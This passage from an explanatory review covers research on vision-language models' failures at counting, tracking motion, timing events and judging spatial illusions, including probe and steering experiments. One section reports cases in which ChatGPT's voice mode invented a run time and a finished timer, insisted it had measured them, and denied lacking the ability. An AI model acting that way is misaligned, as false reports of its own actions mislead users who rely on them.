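They also compared the models with children, using 20 of the questions and 20 children at each of four ages, all from one school. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the average three-year-old but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a difference of only four answers on a test this short. Most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds.

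Scores have since risen sharply. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists BabyVision scores of 85.7% for Kimi K3, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, which is less than four points below the adults' score. The card lists all three models at maximum reasoning effort, and they could write and run Python code, for example to enlarge part of a picture. The improvement from 49.7% therefore reflects both better models and better tools.

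The card doesn't break the scores down by puzzle, so it is unclear whether the newer models can count hidden blocks. They have probably improved at following lines, since GPT-6 Astra did well on the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench.

### Keeping track of things that move

*Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) introduced VSTAT, a test with 1,500 questions about 834 video clips, some computer-generated and some of real events. The questions cannot be answered from a single frame. They ask, for instance, how many pages someone turned, which word someone typed, or which cup hides an object after several swaps.

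Members of the research team scored 90.5% on VSTAT questions they hadn't written. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4% with little thinking and 43.9% with a lot, which is only modestly better than always giving the most common answer. None of the open models beat that baseline. The published scores don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

To find out why the scores were so low, Yu and colleagues used a few simple animations that they could describe completely in words. In one, a die rolls and the model has to count how often a certain face lands on the bottom. Its written transcript lists the three visible faces and the direction of the roll at every step. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered perfectly from the transcript. It did much worse from the video, even when the clip lasted only 5 seconds, and it did no better than guessing on clips longer than 10 seconds.

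One possible reason is that Gemini gets only one frame per second and a roll can take a fifth of a second. Yu and colleagues therefore slowed 5-second clips to a fifth of their speed, so every event lasted at least a second. The average score on these clips rose only from 51.4% to 53.6%. Always giving the most common answer would score 39.2%.

The perfect score on the transcript shows that Gemini can work out how a die rolls and keep count through a list of events. Its errors must therefore arise between receiving the frames and forming such a list. Yu and colleagues conclude that perception is the main obstacle and add that even the best models can't reliably write the transcripts themselves.

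But besides describing what they saw, the people who wrote the transcript had already decided where one roll ends and the next begins and which details matter. From the video, the model has to make these decisions itself while keeping count. Some of the failure may also come from the sampling, even when the clips are slowed down, because slowing them guarantees only about one frame per event, and a single still may not show which way a die is rolling.

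In over half of the failures that Yu and colleagues examined, Gemini misidentified an event in its written reasoning. For example, it reported that the left and right cups had swapped places when the centre and right cups had. In other failures, it confused things that look alike. In a volleyball clip, it gave the same player a new shirt number at every touch of the ball.

A smaller group of errors came from reasoning rather than perception. For example, Gemini correctly reported that the centre and right cups had changed places and that the object had been under the centre one, but then said the object was still in the centre. It made no such mistakes when working from the transcript of the die, so video may make its reasoning less reliable as well as its perception.

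### What has improved since 2025

*Ropedia Xperience 2* gave the same 500 questions to GPT-5, from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, both with high reasoning effort, as well as to Gemini 2.5 Pro, another model from 2025:

| Type of question | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 90.4% | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| Depth | 92.8% | 91.6% | 97.6% |
| Height | 95.2% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
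| Rotation | 56.6% | 72.3% | 69.9% |
| Translation (movement without turning) | 42.9% | 50.0% | 54.8% |
| Distance | 17.9% | 27.4% | 33.3% |
| **All** | **65.8%** | **71.8%** | **74.2%** |

The 2025 models already answered most questions about position, depth and height correctly, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI's model improved most on rotation, where it answered 13 more of the 83 questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro still has the highest total, so these results mainly show OpenAI catching up rather than the best score rising.

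All three models did worst on distance. This is compatible with the finding that models make estimates in metres about as well as people do, because this test is scored by plain accuracy rather than mean relative accuracy, and nobody has published human scores on it.

Scores rose more clearly on the original VSI-Bench, from about 46% for the best model of 2024 to 60.5% for Gemini 3 Pro a year later. They rose most on BabyVision, though with the help of Python.

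## Duration: timing events in video and time passing in a conversation

A single picture shows where things are, but not how long anything lasted. Suppose a user sends a model a clip of somebody making breakfast and asks four questions about time:

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| When does she open the fridge? | The frames and the time of each one |
| How long does it stay open, and is the clip in slow motion? | The same, plus how fast things normally move |
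| What time does the clock on the wall show? | A single frame |
| How many minutes ago did I send you this clip? | A clock outside the video |

Mistakes on the four questions have different causes, though they are easy to lump together as "AI can't tell the time". The model's input doesn't contain the answer to the last question unless the software adds a time to each message, so a model that gets it wrong hasn't misperceived anything.

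### What one frame a second can catch

Suppose a cup takes 0.3 seconds to fall off a table. If the fall is equally likely to start at any moment, a system that samples one frame a second has a 30% chance of capturing any of it. The chance is the length of the event multiplied by the frame rate, up to 100%. At two frames a second it is 60%, and at four frames a second the system always captures at least one frame of the fall.

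One frame is often not enough to show a movement, and even at four frames a second, the fall appears in two frames only 20% of the time. Counting events is even harder. If five cups fall at irregular moments, a system that samples one frame a second has a 0.24% chance of catching all five. If a lamp flashes exactly once a second, the same system captures every frame at the same point in the cycle, so the lamp looks either always on or always off.

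In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 questions about brief events, such as a ball changing direction or a button flashing on a screen. Of the 609 events they timed, 87.7% lasted a second or less. People got 84.3% right on a sample of 200 questions, while the best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, got 39.6% right on the full set. This gap probably overstates the difference somewhat, because a model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it picked the right option in every shuffled order. People gave only 300 answers in total, so the same rule can't have applied to most of their questions.

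Sampling too few frames explains some of the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% at one frame a second and 38.3% at five, but did no better at 16. Liu and colleagues had two people check whether the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer 300 of the questions. At eight frames a second, the frames were sufficient for 278 to 291 questions, depending on the model. The open models they checked still answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly, so most of these models' errors arose after they had received the evidence.

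Some of the correct answers didn't depend on seeing the event. When Liu and colleagues deleted the frames that showed it, Qwen3.6-27B's score fell by about half, from 30.7% to 15.7%. The published results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

### Losing track of repeated events

*The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.6 Flash could count the events in a video and list the time of each. It used 2,190 simple generated animations, each 24 seconds long, because real videos differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a mistake. In each animation, a ball hits the walls, an object blinks, or a diagram switches from one state to another. The event happens up to 12 times, at rates from one every two seconds to four a second.

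It did best when the evidence stayed on screen. For the diagram, which stays in its new state until the next switch, it reliably counted up to 12 switches at rates of up to one a second. Counting reliably here means getting at least eight of ten clips right at that count and at every lower one. It couldn't reliably count even a single blink at any rate tested. Overall, it got 37.1% of the diagram clips right, 19.6% of the ball clips and 6.4% of the blinking clips.

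Gemini received about one frame a second, and six of the eight event rates were faster than that, so in many of these clips it could not have seen every event. In clips with at least five events at 2.5 or more a second, it counted correctly only 0.2% of the time and listed 28% as many events as had occurred. About 71% of the timestamps it listed matched a real event, but the scoring allowed an error of half the gap between events, so almost any timestamp within the active stretch would have matched one.

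Baskar and colleagues then gave Gemini four frames a second of the ball clips. The share of correct counts rose from 19.6% to 29.3%, but the F1 score for its timestamps, which combines the share of listed events that are real with the share of real events listed, fell from 36.6% to 3.7%. Baskar and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can count better without following the events. That is true, but the timestamps may also have got worse because the separately supplied frames may have lacked the time labels that Google's video interface adds. With scoring this lenient, 3.7% suggests that Gemini's times no longer matched the clips' time scale at all, or that it had mostly stopped giving readable times.

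They also gave Gemini only the three frames around each bounce, which raised its accuracy to 68.6%. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to five bounces but fell to almost zero at ten or more, even though dividing the number of frames by three would have given the answer. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right moments, but Gemini also had trouble keeping track of a long series. On the diagram clips, the same method lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 6.3%, perhaps because the model needed the frames in between to follow the changes of state.

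Changing the prompt barely affected Gemini's accuracy on the ball clips, which stayed between 19.3% and 20.4% whether it was asked to answer directly, reason step by step, check its own list or act as an expert auditor.

### Asking yes or no instead of when

A model that gives the wrong time for an event may still have recognised the event. Huang, Devereux and Wang (2026), in *Your VLM Already Knows When*, tested this on Charades-STA, a set of 3,720 questions about home videos that last about half a minute. Each question describes an action, such as somebody sitting down on a couch, and the model has to say when the action starts and ends.

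An answer counts as right if it overlaps the true interval for at least half of the total time the two cover. Suppose the action lasts from second 10 to second 18. An answer of 12 to 20 overlaps it for 6 of the 10 seconds the two intervals cover, so it scores 0.6 and passes. An answer of 14 to 22 overlaps it for 4 of 12 seconds, so it scores 0.33 and fails.

Huang and colleagues asked four open models for the times directly. They then put the question differently to the same models, without any training:

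1. Take short clips from 12 evenly spaced points in the video and ask about each one whether it shows the action, yes or no.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to "yes", whatever it actually answers.
3. Take eight more clips around each of the three most promising points and ask again.
4. Choose the best point and return the eight seconds centred on it.

| Model | Asked for times | Asked yes or no | Gain in points |
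|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 3.8% | 53.4% | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4% | 56.8% | 28.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.05% | 47.0% | 47.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 2.3% | 39.7% | 37.4 |

The method uses probabilities because the model answers "yes" too rarely. In one check, it answered "no" for 88.3% of clips, although 27.9% of them came from the action. But the typical probability of "yes" was higher for clips from the action (0.20) than for the others (0.04), and the clip with the highest probability fell within the action in 66% of videos.

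Huang and colleagues conclude that the way of asking limits these models more than perception does. The experiment shows that the models recognise far more than their timestamps suggest. The size of the gain is misleading, though, because the direct question was a poor test of what the models could do. InternVL2 tended to return the whole video as its answer, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video failed to give two readable numbers 69% of the time. The direct version also supplied only 16 frames, without timestamps, while the yes-or-no version used 36 clips of three frames each. The yes-or-no version's eight-second answer came from the average length of actions in the training data, information the direct version didn't have.

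Qwen2.5-VL offers a fairer comparison, because it has its own trained method for handling video times. With that method it scores 53.6%, only 3.2 points below the yes-or-no version. But simply writing the time of each frame into the prompt lowered Qwen's score from 37.0% to 18.5% on a subset of 400 questions, partly because a third of the answers were no longer in the requested format.

The method also reveals little about how long an action lasted, since it always gives a duration of eight seconds (less at the edge of a video). Huang and colleagues tried to estimate the length from the spread of the high probabilities, but the spread did not correlate with the true length. Asking the model whether the action starts in a given clip was worse by 45 points. Perception is clearly still a problem in cooking videos of almost seven minutes, where even the best model placed only 13.0% of actions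 correctly and usually chose a point outside the action.

### Confident timestamps

Huang and colleagues also checked whether models are uncertain when they give wrong timestamps. They tested three models trained for timing (TimeChat, LITA and VTG-LLM) and measured entropy, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one continuation. Between 77% and 80% of the wrong answers had low entropy, meaning their token probabilities showed high confidence.

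Entropy is slightly better than guessing at detecting errors, but nearly useless as a warning. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, was 0.54 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Huang and colleagues overstate the case by calling it worse than a random classifier, on the grounds that its F1 score is below 0.36 and random guessing, by their figure, gets 0.50. When the detector flags only high-entropy answers, it catches just 20% to 23% of the errors, so its F1 can't exceed about 0.37 even if every alarm is correct. These results come from different models than those in the yes-or-no comparison, and none of them is recent.

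### How fast the film is running

People can often tell that a film is in slow motion from the way water splashes or somebody runs. In *Seeing Fast and Slow*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected 111 videos whose playback speed was known and asked Gemini 2.5 to estimate the speed from eight frames a second. Its answers were typically off by a factor of 4.8. For a clip slowed to a tenth of real speed, that would mean an answer of about a fiftieth or a half. Human experts were typically off by a factor of 1.6, and their estimates correlated with the true speeds at 0.88, compared with 0.43 for Gemini's.

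The experts had an advantage because they could adjust the playback until the movement looked natural. Wu and colleagues gave Gemini a similar chance by changing the clip's speed according to its estimate and asking again, and its typical error fell to a factor of 3.4. A video model they trained for the task had a typical error of a factor of 1.9. The frames evidently contain most of the information that people use, and Gemini 2.5 used it poorly.

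Gemini also did poorly at detecting changes of speed. When shown a two-second clip and asked whether the speed changed in the middle, it was right 59.5% of the time. A simple program that measures movement between frames was right 80.4% of the time, and the trained model 92.4%. If Gemini sampled the clip at its default rate, it received only about two frames. Gemini 2.5 dates from 2025, and the study has no scores for newer general models.

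### Shapes that exist only in motion

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces *SpookyBench*, a set of 451 videos whose content is visible only by comparing frames, because each frame alone looks like random black and white dots. In most of them, the dots inside a word or shape drift one way and those outside drift the other. The shape is obvious while the video plays and vanishes when it is paused. Six people identified 98% of the hidden content, while all 29 models in the results scored 0%.

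This shows what a model can miss when it describes each frame and then compares the descriptions, although it doesn't test duration. If every frame is noise, the descriptions contain nothing useful to compare.

Low frame rates can't be the whole explanation, because four of the models scored 0% at every rate Upadhyay and colleagues tried, from 1 to 30 frames a second. But people also scored 0% at one frame a second and needed about 20 to do well, so even a very good model can't succeed if it receives only one frame a second. Two models trained on 400 of the videos still scored 0% on the rest.

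Performance did improve when a conventional program computed where the motion changes and drew those edges onto the frames. GPT-4o then got 59.1% right and Qwen2-VL-7B 51.5%. They could recognise the shapes once the motion was visible in a single frame. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture can't extract such patterns. This is plausible for the models they tested, but 400 videos is a small training set, and the newest commercial model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

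### Reading a clock and keeping time

Reading a clock face is a spatial judgment. The model has to tell the hands apart and judge their angles in a single picture, without needing to sense how much time is passing. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, most models struggle with this too. The article gives no scores, so we can't tell from it how far current models fall short of people.

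The article is mainly about a different failure. In a video that went viral in April 2026, a TikTok user known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him while he ran a mile. It gave him a made-up time and insisted that the time had been measured. An interviewer showed the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called the problem "a known issue". He said the voice model couldn't start a timer or keep track of time, and that it might take another year before this worked well.

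Husk then played Altman's answer to ChatGPT, which replied that Altman was talking about other voice models and that it "definitely" had the ability. Husk asked it to time another mile and said almost at once that he had finished. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT gave his time as 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

A reporter describes a similar experience in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*. While baking cookies, she asked the voice mode for a ten-minute timer. It said it had started one and would alert her when the time was up. Half an hour later it still hadn't, and when she asked, it assured her it had timed the ten minutes perfectly.

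The voice model invented these measurements rather than misperceiving something. By Altman's account it had no stopwatch, so there was no reading for it to get wrong. It did have a prior about running, and 7:42 is an ordinary time for a mile. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs also relies on a prior, but it could have found the right answer in the picture. The voice model could only have answered correctly by saying that it couldn't time the run.

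The model therefore needs access to a timer, or at least the information that it lacks one. Better vision or hearing wouldn't fix the fault. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT's text model also seems to make up an answer when asked how long a conversation has lasted. A timestamp on every message would let the model work out the answer.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has since fixed the timer. The model in Husk's April video was already old. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who tried its successor before release, the voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model until July 2026. OpenAI then replaced that model with GPT-Live, which can pass work to the newer GPT-5.5 in the background. OpenAI (2026) lists another update to the voice models on 9 September. A newer model with access to tools could plausibly run a timer, but neither update is evidence that OpenAI's voice mode now does.

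### How long models think their own work takes

Models are no better at estimating how long their own answers take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four language models 68 text tasks, such as writing code or a short story, and asked them beforehand how many seconds each would take. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated, with typical estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time.

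OpenAI's models gave durations typical of a person, often minutes for work that took them seconds. Their training data contains plenty of information about how long people take, but a model can't infer the speed of its own hardware from a prompt. Garikaparthi gives the example of a model generating 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a fast processor and 20 seconds on a home computer, even though the text would be the same.

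When given random pairs of tasks, the models picked the longer one almost every time. Garikaparthi then selected 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only two right. This shows that GPT-5 relies on apparent difficulty, but the pairs were chosen to make that rule fail, and some of the differences were tiny (such as 8.3 seconds against 8.4). Apparent difficulty is still a useful guide for ordinary tasks.

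Even after finishing a task, the models misjudged how long it had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took it 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 for tasks that took it 19. In another test, both models used tools to do six longer jobs, such as building a web page. GPT-4o answered "30 seconds" for jobs that had run for ten minutes. Four of its six jobs ended after 609 to 616 seconds, which suggests that they hit a time limit before finishing.

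Feedback improved the estimates. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, for example that it had estimated 120 seconds for something that took 28.8. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times the actual time on five tasks before the feedback to 2.3 times on five new tasks afterwards. The two sets of tasks differed, so some of the improvement may be luck, and individual estimates were still off by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi takes these remaining errors as a sign that the model can't reliably apply a correction. But GPT-5 had lacked any measurement of its own speed, and its estimates became much more accurate once the feedback provided one.

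## Where in the model the error arises

GPT-5 misjudged its own speed because nothing in its input contained that information. A photograph of a five-legged dog does show the fifth leg, so a model that answers "four" must have lost the information, or failed to use it, somewhere between the picture and the answer. There are three accounts of where this happens:

- **Early loss.** The language model works only from the visual tokens, so it can't recover a detail they lack. The encoder and the connector (the smaller network between the encoder and the language model) compress the picture and drop some detail. If they drop the fifth leg, the model can't count it.
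- **Misreading.** The visual tokens do contain the fifth leg. But turning what they contain into a number word is a separate step, which the model has to learn, and it has learned this step badly. It may therefore register every leg and still give the wrong number.
- **Override.** The visual tokens contain the fifth leg, but recognising a dog also makes "four" a likely answer, whatever the picture shows. When the two conflict, the prior outweighs the evidence.

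The three accounts predict different mistakes. Early loss should be worst for small or crowded objects, whatever they are. Misreading should also affect things that have no usual number, such as stones on a board. Override should make the model give the usual number, but less often when it doesn't recognise the subject. All three accounts can be true of the same model.

### Evidence of early loss

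Video is the clearest case, because an event that falls between two sampled frames never reaches the model. SpookyBench may be another, because its shapes exist only in the motion between frames.

*Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs* (Le, Irawan and Vo, 2026) tested ten open models, with 3 to 11 billion parameters, on counting 3 to 12 simple shapes in generated still images with 32 layouts. Average accuracy was 39.1% when each shape was small and sat in the middle of a patch, 53.0% with larger circles, and between 10.9% and 28.2%, depending on the layout, when the shapes were packed closely together. These differences are what we would expect if information is lost early in the model.

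Another of their results fits less well with the idea that cutting an object into pieces causes the loss. If it did, models should do worst when each object sits on a corner where four patches meet, but they averaged 45.5% there, better than for objects in the middle of a patch. Objects on a corner may be harder to miss because they appear in four patches instead of one.

Some errors in this test can't come from the vision part of the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted two objects correctly 99.3% of the time and never got 11 right, but it got 12 right 20.1% of the time. Twelve objects are no easier to see than eleven, so the model seems to avoid the answer "11".

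Researchers can also compare the vectors that enter the connector with those that leave it. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) does this for three open models by checking whether images with similar vectors before the connector still have similar vectors afterwards, and by trying to reconstruct the original patch vectors. But a vector can change a lot without losing the number of legs, so looking for the number itself is more direct.

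### Reading the leg count with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute while it processes an image. To build a probe for leg count, researchers record one layer's activations for thousands of pictures of animals with known leg counts. They then find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for five-legged animals and low for four-legged ones. If the probe also classifies new pictures correctly, the leg count can be read from that layer's activations. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the count itself.

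Vo and colleagues did this with LLaVA-OneVision-S, an open model whose language model has only half a billion parameters. They trained the probes on 5,598 pictures of mammals and tested them on 696 more, and then did the same with plain drawings of four or five rectangles:

| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
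| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model itself | 49.71% | 65.52% |
| Guessing | 50.00% | 50.00% |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, even though a probe on its last layer could usually distinguish them from the others. Information lost early in the model can therefore explain only a small part of its errors.

Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the evidence with memorised knowledge, but this model evidently also misreads the evidence. It got more than a third of the groups of rectangles wrong, although such groups have no usual number to memorise and the probe on the last layer classified all of them correctly. The probe for animals may also have partly detected traces left by the image generator instead of legs, which is less of a concern for plain rectangles.

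Le and colleagues used a different kind of probe, a small object detector attached at various points in the model. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector locates objects. The score fell from 0.554 at the connector to 0.282 inside the language model in Qwen2.5-VL, and from 0.705 to 0.372 in Qwen3-VL. Le and colleagues conclude that visual evidence fades in the language layers. But a low score shows only that the information couldn't be recovered with this probe. A language model may also no longer need the exact outlines of objects once it has encoded how many there are.

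### Readable information that the model may not use

The main objection to probes is that a model needn't use the information a probe can read. The model's activations contain thousands of numbers, and some patterns in them may have no effect on the answer. The probe may also have memorised its training examples. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), which studies counting in text-only models, points to the usual check, called a control task. Researchers train the same probe on arbitrary labels, and if it learns those just as well, its success on the real labels means little.

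*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) gives an example of information that can be read from a model's internal layers but has little effect on its answer. The study used bistable images, which people can see in two ways, and a "logit lens", which applies a model's output layer to an earlier layer to see which word would result. At some image positions the result was "2". But when the researchers altered these positions one at a time, most of the changes barely affected whether the model favoured "2" or "1" in its answer.

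The best way to address the objection is to change the model's activations and see how its answer changes. If removing a piece of information changes the answer as predicted, the model uses that information.

These experiments show only where a repair works, which may not be where the error began. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) give this warning in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*. They gave models pictures of cards with prices and other facts, and asked them to choose a set that met several conditions. Gemma-3-27B read every fact on single cards correctly, but chose a valid set from eight cards only 19.75% of the time. Replacing a model's activations with those from a clean run could repair failed choices, but an error that began in layer 5, for example, may still disappear when researchers replace the activations in layer 30.

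### Counting stones on a Go board

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) split counting into three steps: picking out each object, registering how many there are, and naming the number. They trained a tiny VLM from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had learned. It learned to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones on a Go board only up to 49. The boards held a varying number of white stones, so the model couldn't judge the number of black stones by how full the board was.

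The model was always right with up to 49 black stones and always wrong with 50 to 99, although it still counted characters perfectly in that range.

To find out whether the model had lost information about the stones, Pang and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether each patch contained a black stone, then added up its detections. The total was right even for boards with 120 stones, although the probe was trained only on boards with up to 49. They then took boards whose stones the model could count and masked the tokens of a few stones. When they masked up to three, the model's answer almost always fell by exactly that number, and when they masked five, it did so about three quarters of the time. This answers the objection that a probe can find information the model doesn't use, at least for boards with up to 49 stones.

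The model could also compare quantities it couldn't name. It was given a board of stones and a row of characters and asked whether there were as many stones as characters. With 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Pang and colleagues conclude that the first two steps work and that naming the number fails. The model's wrong counts clustered on a few values, such as 49, 5 and 6, which supports this conclusion.

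The comparison is better evidence for this conclusion than the probe. The probe shows that the tokens encode where each stone is, but the researchers, not the model, added up the stones. Each stone also fitted the patches exactly, which made the model about as unlikely as possible to lose information early.

Pang and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-VL-32B, on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy dropped with more than five stones and was close to zero at 15. But the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and probes remained over 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the language model.

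This rules out early loss for Qwen3-VL on these boards, but the rest of the explanation is harder to apply to it. The tiny model failed on numbers it had never seen pictured, whereas Qwen3-VL has surely seen many pictures of eight or ten things with the number in the caption. Its errors also differ in that they scatter widely around the true count. It may be estimating without adding up the stones, in which case it has no correct total to misname. Misnaming a correct total and estimating without one both count as misreading in a broad sense, because information about the stones gets through and there is no usual number to override it.

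### Steering the count, and asking again

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) looked for the true count in the activations of four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used generated pictures of one to nine objects and photographs from CountBench. They trained three probes on the activations at the last word of the question: one to read the true count, one to predict the model's answer, and one to predict whether that answer was wrong.

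Most types of probe averaged an F1 score above 80% for the true count, while the two weaker models answered only 24% to 43% of the questions about generated pictures correctly. The true count also became readable in earlier layers than the model's own answer did, and some types of probe relied on almost entirely different patterns for the two. El-Shangiti and colleagues take this as a sign that models often encode the right count but give a different answer. But all their generated objects had a fixed size and lay on a white background. A probe could therefore partly have measured how much of the picture was coloured, which the white stones on the Go boards guard against.

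They then tried to change the answer in the smallest model, InternVL2-1B. Suppose a picture shows seven objects and the model answers six. The probe has a list of weights for each number, and subtracting the list for six from the list for seven gives a direction that leads from one to the other. El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed the activations in that direction:

direction = (w_true − w_answer) ÷ ‖w_true − w_answer‖

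new activations = old activations + α × s × direction

Here *w* is the list of weights for a number, *s* is the typical size of the old activations, and α sets the strength of the push. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% for objects that differed in colour and shape, and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets of pictures. Pushing in a random direction didn't help, and pushing too hard did damage.

This shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model had the right count. The researchers needed the true number to calculate the direction, and a push towards "seven" could produce the answer "seven" even if the model had not registered seven objects.

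The correction method doesn't require knowing the right answer. When the error probe predicts a mistake, the software repeats the question and adds that the model's previous answer was "definitely wrong". This raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on average without retraining the model. The largest gain was 15.6 points, from 34.6% to 50.2%, for InternVL2-4B.

The probe explains only part of the improvement. Asking again about every picture worked as well or better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, including the best one, where it reached 50.9%. The probe helped most with InternVL2-1B, whose accuracy stayed the same or fell on three of the four generated sets when it was asked again about every picture.

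A model could also gain this way without any hidden count. If it is wrong 74% of the time, learns each time that it was wrong, and then picks one of the other eight numbers at random, its accuracy rises by about nine points. InternVL2-1B gained between 5 and 11 points on the generated sets. Some larger models gained more than random picking would give them. On one set, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 67.0% to 77.5%, when random picking would have added about four points. It may have counted again, or its first answers may often have been off by one, which makes the next guess easier.

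Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, provide more direct evidence of misreading. They tested seven VLMs on pictures of simple shapes and traced most errors to the output layer, which turns the last activations into words. Retraining only this layer raised accuracy by up to 21%, so the activations it receives must already have contained the information. The retrained layer works much like a linear probe, but it also improves the model's own answers.

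### CounterCount: when the usual number wins

Stones and coloured shapes have no usual number, so they can't be used to test override. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 554 pairs of generated photographs. In each pair, one picture is normal and the other shows an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. People checked all the pairs, which cover 379 subjects, from insects to logos. Most of the numbers are small, so plain miscounting should be rare.

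Sixteen models answered multiple-choice questions about the pictures with their reasoning switched off. Fourteen were open, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The sixteen averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and **49.5% on the altered ones**. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but those scores are from majority votes of 25 people per picture, so they overstate how well one person does.

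On the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their errors were the usual number. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, only about a third of their errors would have been the usual number, so this is good evidence of override.

The models gave the usual number far more often when a part was missing (64% to 67%) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%). That also fits, since only an extra part is there to be seen. Miscounting still contributed to the errors, because accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the correct answer was two but 20% when it was seven or more.

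Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. The picture itself must therefore trigger the usual number. Alzahrani and colleagues then tried four ways of weakening it:

| Change | Models | Gain in accuracy | Drop in usual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 points | 4.8 points |
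| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Switch on thinking mode | 4 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Redirect attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

The last of these changes the model's internal computation. Attention determines how much each input token influences the next step. Alzahrani and colleagues had found that attention to the counted parts was 35.2% higher in Qwen3-VL-8B when it answered correctly, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. They therefore doubled or tripled the weight of the tokens covering these parts in a small share of the model's attention units, and in some versions blocked the rest of the picture.

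Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. Their experiment supports this for only a small share of the errors. The 3.3-point gain is a generous estimate, because the researchers marked the right place in every picture and kept the best of 12 settings for each model. Models trail people by 48 points on these pictures. If looking in the wrong place were the main cause, directing models to the right place should have closed much more of that gap.

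### The Watanabe illusion

The most detailed look inside a model making spatial judgments comes from an illusion that also misleads people. A short slanted line in the lower left of the picture points exactly at the top dot in a column of 11 down the right edge, but to most people it seems to point lower. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues tested 131 people. The average choice fell between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and only six people chose the right one. Five models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave two right answers in 299 tries.

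Probes on Qwen2.5-VL-32B's encoder recovered the angle of the line to within about 2 degrees and the correct dot to within 0.6 of a dot. The model's answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and by 5.6 when it counted from the bottom. It is therefore unlikely that the encoder loses the information needed to answer correctly.

Watanabe and colleagues then used the logit lens on all 64 layers of the language model. When the answer began with "The line would hit the", the correct digit, "1", reached a probability of 40% to 50% around layers 35 to 45, but "5" replaced it in the later layers. They conclude that the late layers overwrite a correct judgment with a human-like mistake, which the model may have learned from the way people describe what they see.

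The model's answers didn't shift when the prompt named the illusion, asked it to ignore prior knowledge or made it reason visually. Nor did they shift with 390 different introductions, including descriptions of the observer as a sniper or an octopus. A hint moved the average answer by 1.25 dots, but the average came close to the top dot only when the prompt revealed the right answer.

A simpler explanation also fits Qwen's errors. They imply an average answer of 5.2 when it counts from the top and 5.4 when it counts from the bottom, even though the fifth dot from the bottom is the seventh from the top. **The model answers "about five" from either end**, which looks more like a default answer on a scale of 11 than a judgment of where the line goes. The "1" in the middle layers may not be a judgment either, since "1" is a very common digit and happened to be the right answer. Watanabe and colleagues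 recommend using pictures in which the correct dot is in the middle of the column, which would help separate the two explanations.

### Perception against memory on altered illusions

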